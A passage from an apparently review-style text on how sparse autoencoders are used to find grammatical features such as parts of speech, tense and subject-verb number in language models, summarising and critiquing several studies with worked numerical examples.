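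Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the models and dictionaries were different and the test was looser, since it compared only decoder directions.

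The stable features are more promising for linguistic research. Their automatic descriptions more often mentioned phrases, syntactic roles and constructions, while those of unstable features tended to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. Removing unstable features also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

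The individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. Similarly, two different pairs of directions can exactly reconstruct the vector (2, 3) in the worked example. A grammatical feature that appears in only one run may therefore reflect real information that another run divides up differently. Checking a few additional seeds is an easy way to find out which features to trust individually.

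### Curves cut into pieces

We should expect seed dependence if a property lies on a curve, because a curve can be cut into pieces in many ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied properties such as days, years, colours and temperatures. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, like the circle on which Mistral 7B represents the days of the week.

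An SAE can represent the days in several ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call *capture*, the same small group of features is active for every day, and their activations together give the day's position on the circle. In *shattering*, each feature covers its own part of the circle, such as a single day. In *dilution*, many overlapping features each cover part of the circle, and no small group of them covers all of it.

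Five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B mostly showed dilution. They needed far more features to reconstruct a curve well than the curve had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each active every ten years, and others for the decade. No single one of these features would show that the model arranges years in order.

Bhalla and colleagues recovered some curves by grouping features that tend to be active together or exclude one another. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions did not work for days, colours and temperatures. Engels and colleagues had found the circle of days in smaller models by grouping on direction, so that method can work but is unreliable.

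Splitting a property into several features is sometimes reasonable. If a model treats the days of the week as seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, one feature per day may describe it quite well. Splitting is more worrying for syntax trees. Recovering them with the structural probe took about 64 dimensions, so a single dictionary feature is unlikely to represent a whole tree.

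### When one direction dominates

The extreme values that Li and Subramani found in a Qwen model are massive activations, which occur at a few entries and tokens, often the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these activations can make an SAE look much better than it is. In the middle layers of ten models, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

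If PC1 accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance, the total share that the SAE leaves unexplained is

$$U_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\,U_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,U_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

Suppose PC1 accounts for 99% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.99$), and the SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance. The unexplained share is only 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, so the reported explained variance would be 99.7%. In the real case of Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1, where most information about grammar would presumably be.

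Massive activations also distort which features researchers choose to study. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text without them. Across five models, the average number of top 50 features with no match in another run ranged from 43.5 to 48, compared with 19 to 27 for 50 random features.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose PC1 is (1, 0) and a token's vector is (10, 0). One feature along PC1 can reconstruct the vector with an activation of 10. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reconstruct it, with activations of 8.33 each, because their second entries cancel. If both solutions fit within TopK's limit on active features, they have the same training loss, so the result depends on the seed. Removing one of the two features leaves a vector of about (5, ±6.67), with a large error in the second entry, so the removed feature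 looks very important.

The L1 penalty favours the single feature, since 10 is less than 16.7. Adding a penalty of this kind to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 increased the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. Removing PC1 before training and adding it back to the reconstruction raised the share to at least 73% in all the models where the top features had been unusually unstable. For an existing SAE, the researcher can exclude features that point partly along PC1 from the ranking.

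Delisle and Tan also tested whether the better ranking helped them change a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. An edit succeeded if it changed the preference when the source sentence had a different subject number, but not when only another noun differed. Leaving out the features along PC1 raised the success rate from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, which has a less dominant PC1, the rate was 64–65% with either ranking. Excluding features along PC1 removes misleading ones, but does not guarantee that the remaining features control agreement.

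### Dictionaries with random parts

A high score for a dictionary is weak evidence of its quality if a partly random dictionary scores just as well. Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial vectors made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in language, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other types only 7–9%, mostly those that appeared most often. A dictionary with good reconstruction scores could therefore easily miss rare grammatical constructions.

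They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. In a milder version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The table gives explained variance for JumpReLU SAEs and scores for editing facts with BatchTopK SAEs. The editing test checks, for example, whether changing a city's country leaves its language unchanged.

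| Version | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| decoder stays near random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| decoder frozen at random values | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| encoder frozen at random values | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Automatic descriptions of the features were also almost as accurate with the mildly restricted decoder (0.88) as after full training (0.90). When a single feature was used to predict topics, sentiment and similar properties, an SAE with a frozen random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, while guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any common property.

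The close matches in the table come from the milder restriction, which still allows considerable learning. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it without breaking the limit. The fully frozen versions are a stricter control, and they did much worse at reconstruction and editing. So training improves the dictionary, but description scores and single-feature predictions are weak evidence that the dictionary has found the network's own features.

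### Dictionaries of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated each feature.

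In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. They were hardly better than chance in a control where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector. Random networks are easier to describe than this control because the same word always enters them as the same vector, and their layers preserve much of that regularity. Zhang and Bowman's probes had benefited from the same regularity in an untrained LSTM.

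In random networks, most features were active on one or a few tokens, such as a feature in the untrained Pythia-6.9B whose most strongly activating examples all contained "trainers". In trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, and some had accurate descriptions despite this variety.

This makes some grammatical features more convincing than others. Even in a network that has learned nothing, a feature for the word "the" could be mistaken for a feature for definite articles. A feature active on plural nouns of many forms, including nouns such as "sheep" when only the context shows they are plural, would be much harder to explain this way.

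### Matryoshka, hierarchical and temporal designs

Several newer designs build assumptions about the structure of language into the SAE. Matryoshka SAEs address splitting and absorption by training nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the representation as well as possible by themselves. Each part includes the one before it, and the last is the full dictionary.

In the earlier example, suppose the first part contains "plural" but not "children". If "plural" is active on "children", the first reconstruction of (1, 1) is (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If absorption makes "plural" inactive there, the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error rises to 2, so training now penalizes absorption.

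Matryoshka SAEs do not solve the other problems. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with rare and common directions, they recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, as did two of the three other types. They found slightly more directions of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. Bhalla and colleagues also included them among the SAEs they tested on curves.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, go further by arranging the features in a tree. A specific feature can be active only if its parent is, so "children" could not replace its parent "plural". The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every level of the tree:

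$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\| h - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{h}_t \Big\|^2$$

where $\hat{h}_t$ is the contribution of the features at level $t$. During training, the method also moves specific features that have become inactive to parents that need more of them.

Cao and colleagues also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the specific concept, because activity alone is not enough to identify a parent. In one tree, an unrelated feature for times such as "today" was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. They report that Tree SAEs found more coherent pairs of general and specific features than earlier designs. With 80 active features per token, Tree SAEs did at least as well as TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, absorption and preserving the language model's predictions.

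Temporal designs use token order. Some encourage activations to change smoothly from one token to the next, and others separate new information from what the context already predicts. Smoothness would suit the subject's number in "The keys to the cabinet are", which has to remain available from "keys" to the verb. It would suit parts of speech less well, since they change with almost every word.

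## Finding grammatical features in a dictionary

To find a dictionary's features for nouns or the past tense, a researcher has to search tens of thousands of candidates, most of them inactive on any given word. The researcher may find one feature that matches the category, a group of features that covers it, or features that respond only to particular words.

### From sentences to a shortlist

The researcher first needs sentences in which the property varies. Minimal pairs isolate one property, but someone has to write them. A treebank offers far more text, but the property correlates with many others in that text.

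The researcher then runs the sentences through the language model, encodes the representations with the SAE and records every feature's activation on every token. To compare whole sentences, the researcher also needs one number per feature for each sentence, such as the feature's highest activation in it.

Then comes the ranking. With pairs, the simplest score for feature $k$ is its average change in activation:

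$$E_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a_k(s_i^+) - a_k(s_i^-)\big]$$

Here $s_i^+$ is the sentence with the property and $s_i^-$ is its partner without it. A feature that is very active on two or three sentences can get a high average, so counting how often the feature responds is also useful. With a tagged corpus, the researcher can train a probe on the activations and rank the features by their weights. An L1 penalty sets most weights to zero, which keeps the list short. But if two features carry the same information, the probe may keep only one of them, so a feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is unrelated to the property.

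The last step is to test the shortlisted features on new sentences. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature description based on a few selected examples as weak evidence, and ask for tests on near misses and counterexamples. A feature for plural nouns should stay active when "keys" is replaced with "children", but not respond to "bus" or the verb "runs", which also end in "s".

### Groups of features for parts of speech

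In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran this search for all 17 part-of-speech tags in Universal Dependencies. They used GUM, an English treebank of about 252,000 tokens from news, academic writing, blogs and other genres. Their SAE has 131,072 features and reads layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, close to the output. For each tag, they trained a probe with an L1 penalty to distinguish words with that tag from all other words.

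The lists were still long. The noun probe gave a non-zero weight to 10,043 features, and the probe for coordinating conjunctions such as "and" used 645. To shorten them, Bondielli and colleagues ranked the features with positive weights and measured coverage, the share of a category's words on which at least one of the top $k$ features is active:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some feature in the top } k \text{ is active on } t\big]$$

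$T_c$ contains all words with tag $c$, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The category's group consists of the smallest number of top features that reaches 95% coverage.

Suppose a corpus has only four nouns, "keys", "cabinet", "guard" and "children". The top feature is active on "keys" and "guard", the second on "keys" and "cabinet", and the third on "children". Coverage rises from 50% to 75% to 100%, so the group has three features. The ranking matters because a feature active on every word of the corpus would reach full coverage by itself without distinguishing nouns from other words.

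The 17 groups together contain 498 different features, and 12% of these belong to more than one group. To find out how specific the groups are, Bondielli and colleagues turned to the treebank's test sentences. Let $M_{c,c'}$ be the share of words with tag $c$ on which the group for tag $c'$ is active. The distinctiveness of a category is

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

The average score is 0.27, compared with 1/17, or about 0.06, if all 17 groups were active on every word. The formula counts how many groups are active on the words of one category, so a score of 1 doesn't show that a group is active only on its own category, although the paper explains it that way. A group could be active on every word in the corpus, and its own category could still score 1 if no other group was active on that category's words.

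The sum in the denominator is the average number of groups active on a word with tag $c$, which is easier to interpret than the ratio. The last column of the table gives this number, calculated from the published scores. The group sizes are calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | Features in the group | Coverage on test sentences | Distinctiveness | Groups active per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
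| Coordinating conjunctions | 4 | 98% | 0.26 | 3.7 |
| Determiners | 11 | 98% | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Prepositions | 16 | 98% | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Nouns | 34 | 95% | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Interjections | 38 | 92% | 0.09 | 9.9 |
| Verbs | 52 | 95% | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| Adjectives | 81 | 94% | 0.31 | 3.1 |

The groups therefore still activate on words from their own categories in new text, but a typical word also activates two or three groups for other categories.

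Short artificial sentences such as "There is a dog" and "I walk" gave a similar result. Bondielli and colleagues counted a category as predicted whenever its group was active. Recall was 94%, so the correct category was nearly always among the predictions, but only 19% of the predictions were correct. That is about five predicted categories per word.

Some of the errors came from features that respond to the start of a text. In "I saw the cute cat", these features were active on "I", so they looked like pronoun features. More sentences beginning with "I" would have reinforced this mistake. The researchers exposed it by putting "1." in front of the sentence, which made the features active on the numeral instead.

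### How much of the signal is word identity?

Bondielli and colleagues' own baselines cast doubt on their conclusion that lexical identity (which word it is) plays a minor role. Macro-F1 in the table is the average F1 over all tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| representation at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| all SAE features at layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
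| the 498 selected features | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| word vectors at layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE features, with a random tag for each word form | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 498 random features | 0.24 | 0.16 |

(At one point the paper's text gives the SAE probe a macro-F1 of 0.97. This looks like a slip, because the paper also puts the gap to the random-tag control at 34–37 points, and 0.42 plus 0.37 is 0.79.)

The selection works, since 498 features do almost as well as the whole dictionary. However, random features are easy to outperform because most features are inactive on most words.

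The paper relies on the control task to argue that word identity does not explain the probe's accuracy, which was 34 points lower with random tags than with real ones. But random tags test only whether a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Words with similar meanings and endings tend to share a part of speech, so a probe can predict many real tags from word identity without memorising each word. The layer-0 vectors contain no context, so they show how well a probe can do from word identity alone, and they score 0.88, the same as the SAE features from layer 30.

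Equal scores don't prove that the two probes use the same information. The features may reflect context that layer 0 lacks, but they may also have lost some details of the word. The dense probe's score of 0.92 shows that layer 30 contains extra information, some of which was lost in the encoding. Reading each word at its first fragment, as Bondielli and colleagues did, may also lower the scores in a generative model.

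The small groups of features for closed classes are weak evidence of grammatical abstraction. English has few coordinating conjunctions, so four features that each respond to one word could cover nearly all of them. Bondielli and colleagues accept this reading and treat group size mainly as a measure of how varied a category's words are. In the artificial sentences, the activity of the determiner features varied only where the determiner did.

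Thirty-four word-specific features could not cover 95% of the nouns in a mixed corpus, so some of the features must respond to many nouns. Those features might still respond to a broad type of meaning or a typical position in the sentence, rather than to the grammatical category.

Ambiguous words would be a better test. A feature for nouns should be active on "keys" in "the keys" but not in "she keys in the code". Bondielli and colleagues did not run this test systematically, but they report that the noun and verb groups overlap on words such as "drink", which suggests that some features respond to the form of the word. They also ran no interventions, so we don't know whether Llama uses any of the 498 features to handle parts of speech.

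### Contrasting sentences in English and Chinese

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) started from pairs of sentences instead of a treebank. They studied 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from plural nouns and relative clauses to metaphor and politeness. Each phenomenon has 50 pairs, in which one sentence contains it and the other lacks it. They searched for corresponding features in the SAEs of all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

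They first kept the quarter of the features whose activation changed most between partners. Then they classified each feature as on or off in each sentence and calculated two scores:

$$PS = P(\text{on with the phenomenon} \mid \text{off without it})$$

$$PN = P(\text{off without the phenomenon} \mid \text{on with it})$$

PS stands for probability of sufficiency and PN for probability of necessity. The final score is their harmonic mean, $2 \cdot PS \cdot PN/(PS + PN)$, which is low if either is low.

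Suppose we test a feature on 50 pairs of sentences, where only one sentence in each pair has a passive verb. The feature is on only in the passive sentence in 38 pairs, on in both sentences in 2, and off in both in 10. It is off in the non-passive sentence in 48 pairs, and in 38 of those it is on in the passive sentence, so PS is 38/48, or 0.79. It is on in the passive sentence in 40 pairs, and in 38 of those it is off in the non-passive sentence, so PN is 38/40, or 0.95. The harmonic mean of PS and PN is 0.86. Both scores describe how the feature responds to the text, not whether it is necessary or sufficient for the model to produce a passive.

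Jing and colleagues count a feature as "on" if its activation is at least its median over the corpus. Taken literally, this definition counts any feature that is inactive in more than half of the sentences as on in every sentence, because its median is 0 and every activation is at least 0. Requiring the activation to exceed the median avoids this problem.

The table gives the average PS and PN of the selected features.

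| Type of phenomenon | English: PS / PN | Chinese: PS / PN |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology (word forms) | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.61 / 0.70 |
| Syntax | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.90 |
| Semantics | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.78 |
| Pragmatics (use in context) | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.74 |

These scores are probably too high, because they come from the same pairs that the researchers used to rank the features. With so many features and only 50 pairs, some will score well by luck. More than half of the 290 highly ranked candidates also failed review. Jing and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the activation patterns, and it accepted 130 candidates as genuine. Three linguists accepted 121, and they agreed with GPT-4o in 96% of cases.

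The pairs can mislead the search. One pair for "be" as a linking verb contrasts "My grandmother was a nurse" with "My grandmother worked as a nurse", which a feature for the word "was" would also separate. A pair for verbal suffixes changes "stabilize" to "stable" and produces "He was able to stable the situation", so a feature that responds to ungrammatical text could affect the ranking.

Jing and colleagues also edited some of the features, setting their activations to 10 or to 0, and asked GPT-4o whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent in the model's text. As a control, they edited random features from the same layer. Raising the features for linking verbs succeeded in 52% of trials, against 24% for random features. Raising those for the past tense succeeded in 12%, against 4%. Switching the past-tense features off succeeded in 48% of trials, against 44% for random features,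 a difference of only two trials at about 50 trials per condition. Raising the past-tense features did produce more past forms, but the text became incoherent.

To compare the two languages, the researchers matched 24 phenomena and calculated the share of the English features that also appeared in the Chinese set:

$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{|\mathrm{English} \cap \mathrm{Chinese}|}{|\mathrm{English}|}$$

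The overlap was higher for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax, and higher in the first 16 layers than in the last 16. Only two of the 24 comparisons concerned morphology, so the result provides little evidence about word forms. Stańczak and colleagues had found shared neurons for grammatical number in multilingual BERT, but the languages they compared all mark number on nouns, whereas Chinese mostly does not.

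### Tense features that are not specific to a tense

In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.1-8B for features that can change a verb's tense. They generated past, present and future versions of sentences in eight languages. They then corrupted the model's input and restored single layers. Restoring the attention output around layer 16 did the most to bring back the correct tense, so they searched for English features at layers 15 and 16.

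The researchers ranked features by how closely their directions matched the vectors of words such as "did" and "will" and, separately, by the weights of a probe trained to predict tense. They tested the features that ranked high both times by having the model complete sentences such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman" with "barks", "barked" or "will bark". They multiplied the features' activations by various factors and kept the combinations that improved accuracy on 30 practice questions for the intended tense. Each question was worth over 3 percentage points, so chance could easily have influenced the choice.

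The researchers first used LLaMA Scope, a published collection of SAEs. When they replaced the model's representations with these SAEs' reconstructions, without changing any feature, accuracy on past-tense questions fell from 81% to 13%. Reconstruction errors caused the drop. The researchers then trained their own SAEs on seven languages, and the reconstructions from these left accuracy almost unchanged.

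The next table shows English accuracy on 500 test questions per tense, with the selected features at both layers multiplied by 5.

| Features multiplied | Past questions | Present questions | Future questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81% | 39% | 77% |
| "past" | 80% | 36% | 84% |
| "present" | 72% | 50% | 81% |
| "future" | 76% | 48% | 82% |

The paper's main success is a gain of 11 points on present-tense questions, but the same edit lowered performance on past-tense questions by 9 points. The "past" features had no effect on past-tense performance in this setting and raised future-tense performance by 7 points, while the "future" features improved present-tense performance more than future-tense performance. Overlap between the lists of selected features explains some of this. Every feature on the past and present lists is also on the future list, and one feature at each layer is on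 all three.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues describe the features as monosemantic, meaning that each stands for one thing. The results fit better with features that respond to verbs or to time in general, and that shift the balance among the three answers when increased. Setting the features to zero lowered accuracy on the intended tense by at most 3 points. The model may represent tense in other ways, as the researchers suggest, or it may make little use of these features.

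The future tense formed the clearest cluster in the feature activations, while past and present were mixed. English always marks the future with "will" in these sentences, so a feature could detect it by responding to the previous word. That might also be why multiplying the English features helped with German past and present questions but hardly with future ones, since German puts its future auxiliary and main verb in different places.

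### Steady features and changing features

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary with two kinds of features. They assumed that the topic of a text stays much the same from word to word while its grammar keeps changing. Training therefore encourages one fifth of the features, called high-level, to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. The remaining features, called low-level, reconstruct what the high-level features leave out.

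Penalising every change would allow the high-level features to be constant everywhere, which would be useless. The loss therefore also compares different texts:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

Here $z_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level activations for token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The loss is low when a token's activations resemble those of the previous token in the same text more than those of tokens in other texts. A second term makes the same comparison in the other direction.

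The researchers tested dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B on exam questions. They labeled each token by exam subject (semantic), the question it came from (contextual), and part of speech (syntactic). High-level activations clustered by subject and question, and low-level activations clustered by part of speech. Matryoshka SAEs also have nested parts but do not compare tokens. They showed no such division, and their first part carried most of the semantic, contextual, and syntactic information.

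Changes in training affected which information probes could recover from a few features. In one version for Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier token instead of its immediate neighbour. Probes limited to five features then became 11 points better at identifying the question and 10 points worse at identifying parts of speech. A researcher looking for grammatical features should therefore check what the SAE's training encouraged, since a poor result may reflect the dictionary's design.

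The experiment's only syntactic labels were parts of speech, so it does not show that the low-level features represent syntax in general. The subject's grammatical number, for example, has to stay available until the verb, so the high-level features might represent it, along with the topic of the text.

### Features for words in their roles

Whether a word is a subject depends on its sentence. A dictionary might have separate features for "subject" and "actor", or a single feature for "actor as subject". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for combined features. They generated sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" from 77 occupations and 5 verbs, so they knew every pairing of word and position and could score the features against those pairings.

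Their hypothesis is that networks store such sentences as tensor product representations. Each word, or filler, has a vector $f$, each role has a vector $r$, and the network adds up their products:

$$\sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top$$

Suppose "actor" is (1, 2), "chef" is (3, 1), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). Then "the actor will see the chef", leaving out the verb, becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

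The first column contains the subject and the second the object. Swapping the two people swaps the columns, whereas adding the two word vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences. In a real network, a further matrix would mix the entries of this table.

The score for a feature is the probability that it is more active on a sentence with the pairing than on one without it, so 50% is chance. TopK SAEs trained without labels scored between 73% and 98% on average, depending on the model. SAEs trained with the known pairings as labels scored 97% or more in all six models. The information was therefore available as directions in every model, but training without labels did not always produce features that matched those directions.

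Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to calculate how a sentence's representation should change when its subject changes. They made this change inside three language models as the models completed a passive version of the sentence. It had almost the same effects as copying in the real representation from the sentence with the new subject, with correlations above 0.999. This supports the view that the models use the structure the formula describes, at least for very regular sentences.

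The subject was always the second word of these sentences, so a feature for "actor as subject" could equally be a feature for "actor as second word". The sentences could not be used to test for a general "subject" feature, because they all had a subject. If each feature stands for one word in one role, a dictionary for natural language also has to grow with every new word and role, and Zhang and McCoy consider the number of features needed for real sentences hopelessly large.

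### Does a category ever correspond to one feature?

In Bondielli and colleagues' data, no part of speech corresponded to a single feature. The probes for determiners, coordinating conjunctions and punctuation each had one feature with by far the largest weight, while those for adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns had no dominant feature. But even coordinating conjunctions needed four features to reach 95% coverage.

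The best candidate for a one-to-one match is a past-tense feature in *LinguaLens*. In a test, it was active on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 80 sentences for each of the suffixes "-er", "-ing", "-less" and "-ness". These controls are quite easy because they leave out other uses of "-ed", as in "the locked cabinet", so the test does not show whether the feature detects the past tense or only the ending. Editing past-tense features also worked only barely better than editing random ones, so a feature that detects the past tense well may still give little control over it.

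The number of features per category also depends on the dictionary and the selection rule. Feature splitting can raise the number in larger dictionaries, and a lower coverage threshold reduces it. Bondielli and colleagues' group for prepositions shrank from 71 features at layer 2 to 35 at layer 15 and 16 at layer 30, while the group for nouns grew from 12 to 38 and then fell to 34 at the same layers. These counts don't measure how many parts Llama itself divides prepositions or nouns into.

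A category can have a single direction in the representation but several features in the dictionary. Absorption can cause this, as with the plural feature that missed "children", and something similar may be true of tense. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) used labelled examples to find distinct, nearly perpendicular directions for tense and aspect, and changed both in generated text by editing representations along them. The overlapping feature lists in *TenseLoC* may therefore reflect how its SAEs divided up tense more than how the language model stores it.

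## Tracing subject-verb number through dictionary features

To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a network has to represent at "keys" that the subject is plural, make that information available at "cabinet", and use it to favour plural verb forms. Researchers have traced all three steps using dictionary features, mostly in small models.

Researchers first looked for subject-verb number in parts of networks that are larger or simpler than dictionary features. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that in 2019 Lakretz and colleagues identified units in LSTM language models that carry out number agreement. Researchers later found an attention head in the transformer Gemma-2B that moves number information in both English and Spanish.

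### Editing a feature and keeping the error

Researchers edit a feature by adding the decoded change in feature activations to the original vector: $h' = h + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z)$. This preserves the SAE's error, the part of the representation that it fails to reconstruct.

Suppose the vector at "keys" is (2, 1, 0.5). The dictionary has a "plural" feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 2, and a "noun" feature with direction (0, 1, 0) and activation 1. The reconstruction is (2, 1, 0), which leaves out the 0.5 in the third entry. Suppose also that the network's preference for "are" is the first entry plus twice the third.

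| What goes into the network | No feature changed | "Plural" switched off |
|---|---|---|
| reconstruction | (2, 1, 0), preference 2 | (0, 1, 0), preference 0 |
| reconstruction plus error | (2, 1, 0.5), preference 3 | (0, 1, 0.5), preference 1 |

The original preference is 3. Switching off the "plural" feature while keeping the error lowers the preference by 2, which is the feature's true effect. Switching it off in the reconstruction without the error lowers the preference by 3, but a third of that drop comes from leaving out the error.

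Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, cancel the error differently, by comparing the reconstruction without the feature to the full reconstruction. This also gives 2 in the example. In a real network the two methods can give different results, because later layers are nonlinear and both of Hoang and colleagues' runs start from a vector that already contains reconstruction error.

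Keeping the error doesn't make an edit convincing by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for several controls:

- A null edit sets $z' = z$ and should leave the output unchanged, as it does in the second row of the table but not in the first.
- An edit of matched size moves the vector equally far in another direction. If this changes the verb just as often, the feature is nothing special.
- Off-target measurements check whether the edit changed anything else, such as the tense of the verb or which verb the model prefers.
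- Replacement values should occur naturally. For number, the researcher can take the value from the other sentence of a minimal pair.

The edit also needs testing in many sentences. Hoang and colleagues switched off the same features in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and found that few features changed the output scores in a consistent direction. Their tasks involved facts, copying, rules and translation rather than subject-verb agreement, so number features may be more consistent.

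### Finding a circuit of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for all the features that contribute to agreement, and for the connections between them. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. The model has six layers and each dictionary has 32,768 features, so there are about 600,000 features in total, any of which can be active at any token.

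Let $m$ be the model's preference for one verb form, such as $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The effect of a feature with activation $a$ is the change in $m$ when the activation takes the value it has in the other sentence of the pair:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(\text{original sentence with } a = a_{\mathrm{other}}) - m(\text{original sentence})$$

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every feature. Attribution patching estimates it from the slope of $m$:

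$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\mathrm{other}} - a)$$

Computing this estimate for all features at once takes two runs of the model and one backward pass, the computation used in training to find slopes.

The estimate is inaccurate when the slope at the original activation differs from the average slope between the two activations. Suppose a plural feature has activation 3 at "keys" and 0 at "key", and the preference for "are" rises one for one with the activation up to 1 but no further. At 3 the slope is zero, so the formula gives an estimate of 0, although lowering the activation to 0 would reduce the preference by 1. Marks and colleagues found such underestimates mainly in the early layers, so they averaged the slope at ten points between the two activations. In the example, the points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The slope is 1 at the first four points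 and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.4 × (−3) = −1.2, which is much closer to the true effect of −1.

The circuit contains every feature whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. It also contains *error nodes*, which represent what an SAE failed to reconstruct at a given place. An error node with a large effect marks a place where the dictionary has missed something that matters for agreement.

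### How much the circuits explain

Marks and colleagues tested four types of sentence. In two of them, other words come between the subject and its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like". To evaluate a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the full model's preference remained:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

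Here $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, in which every component is replaced by its average value. They left the earliest layers intact in this test because many components there respond only to particular words.

On average over the four sentence types, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference. When the same method selected neurons, about 1,500 were needed to account for half. Removing a few nodes was also enough to destroy the model's subject-verb agreement, while hundreds of neurons had to be removed to do the same damage.

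The comparison is biased towards the feature circuits, because a single error node represents a whole vector and can contain far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did moderate harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The dictionaries therefore failed to capture some of the information the model needs for agreement.

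Human annotators also found the agreement features easier to interpret than the agreement neurons, giving them average scores of 62 and 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. The annotators were machine learning researchers, who tended to describe topics such as politics and overlook syntactic patterns such as "plural nouns".

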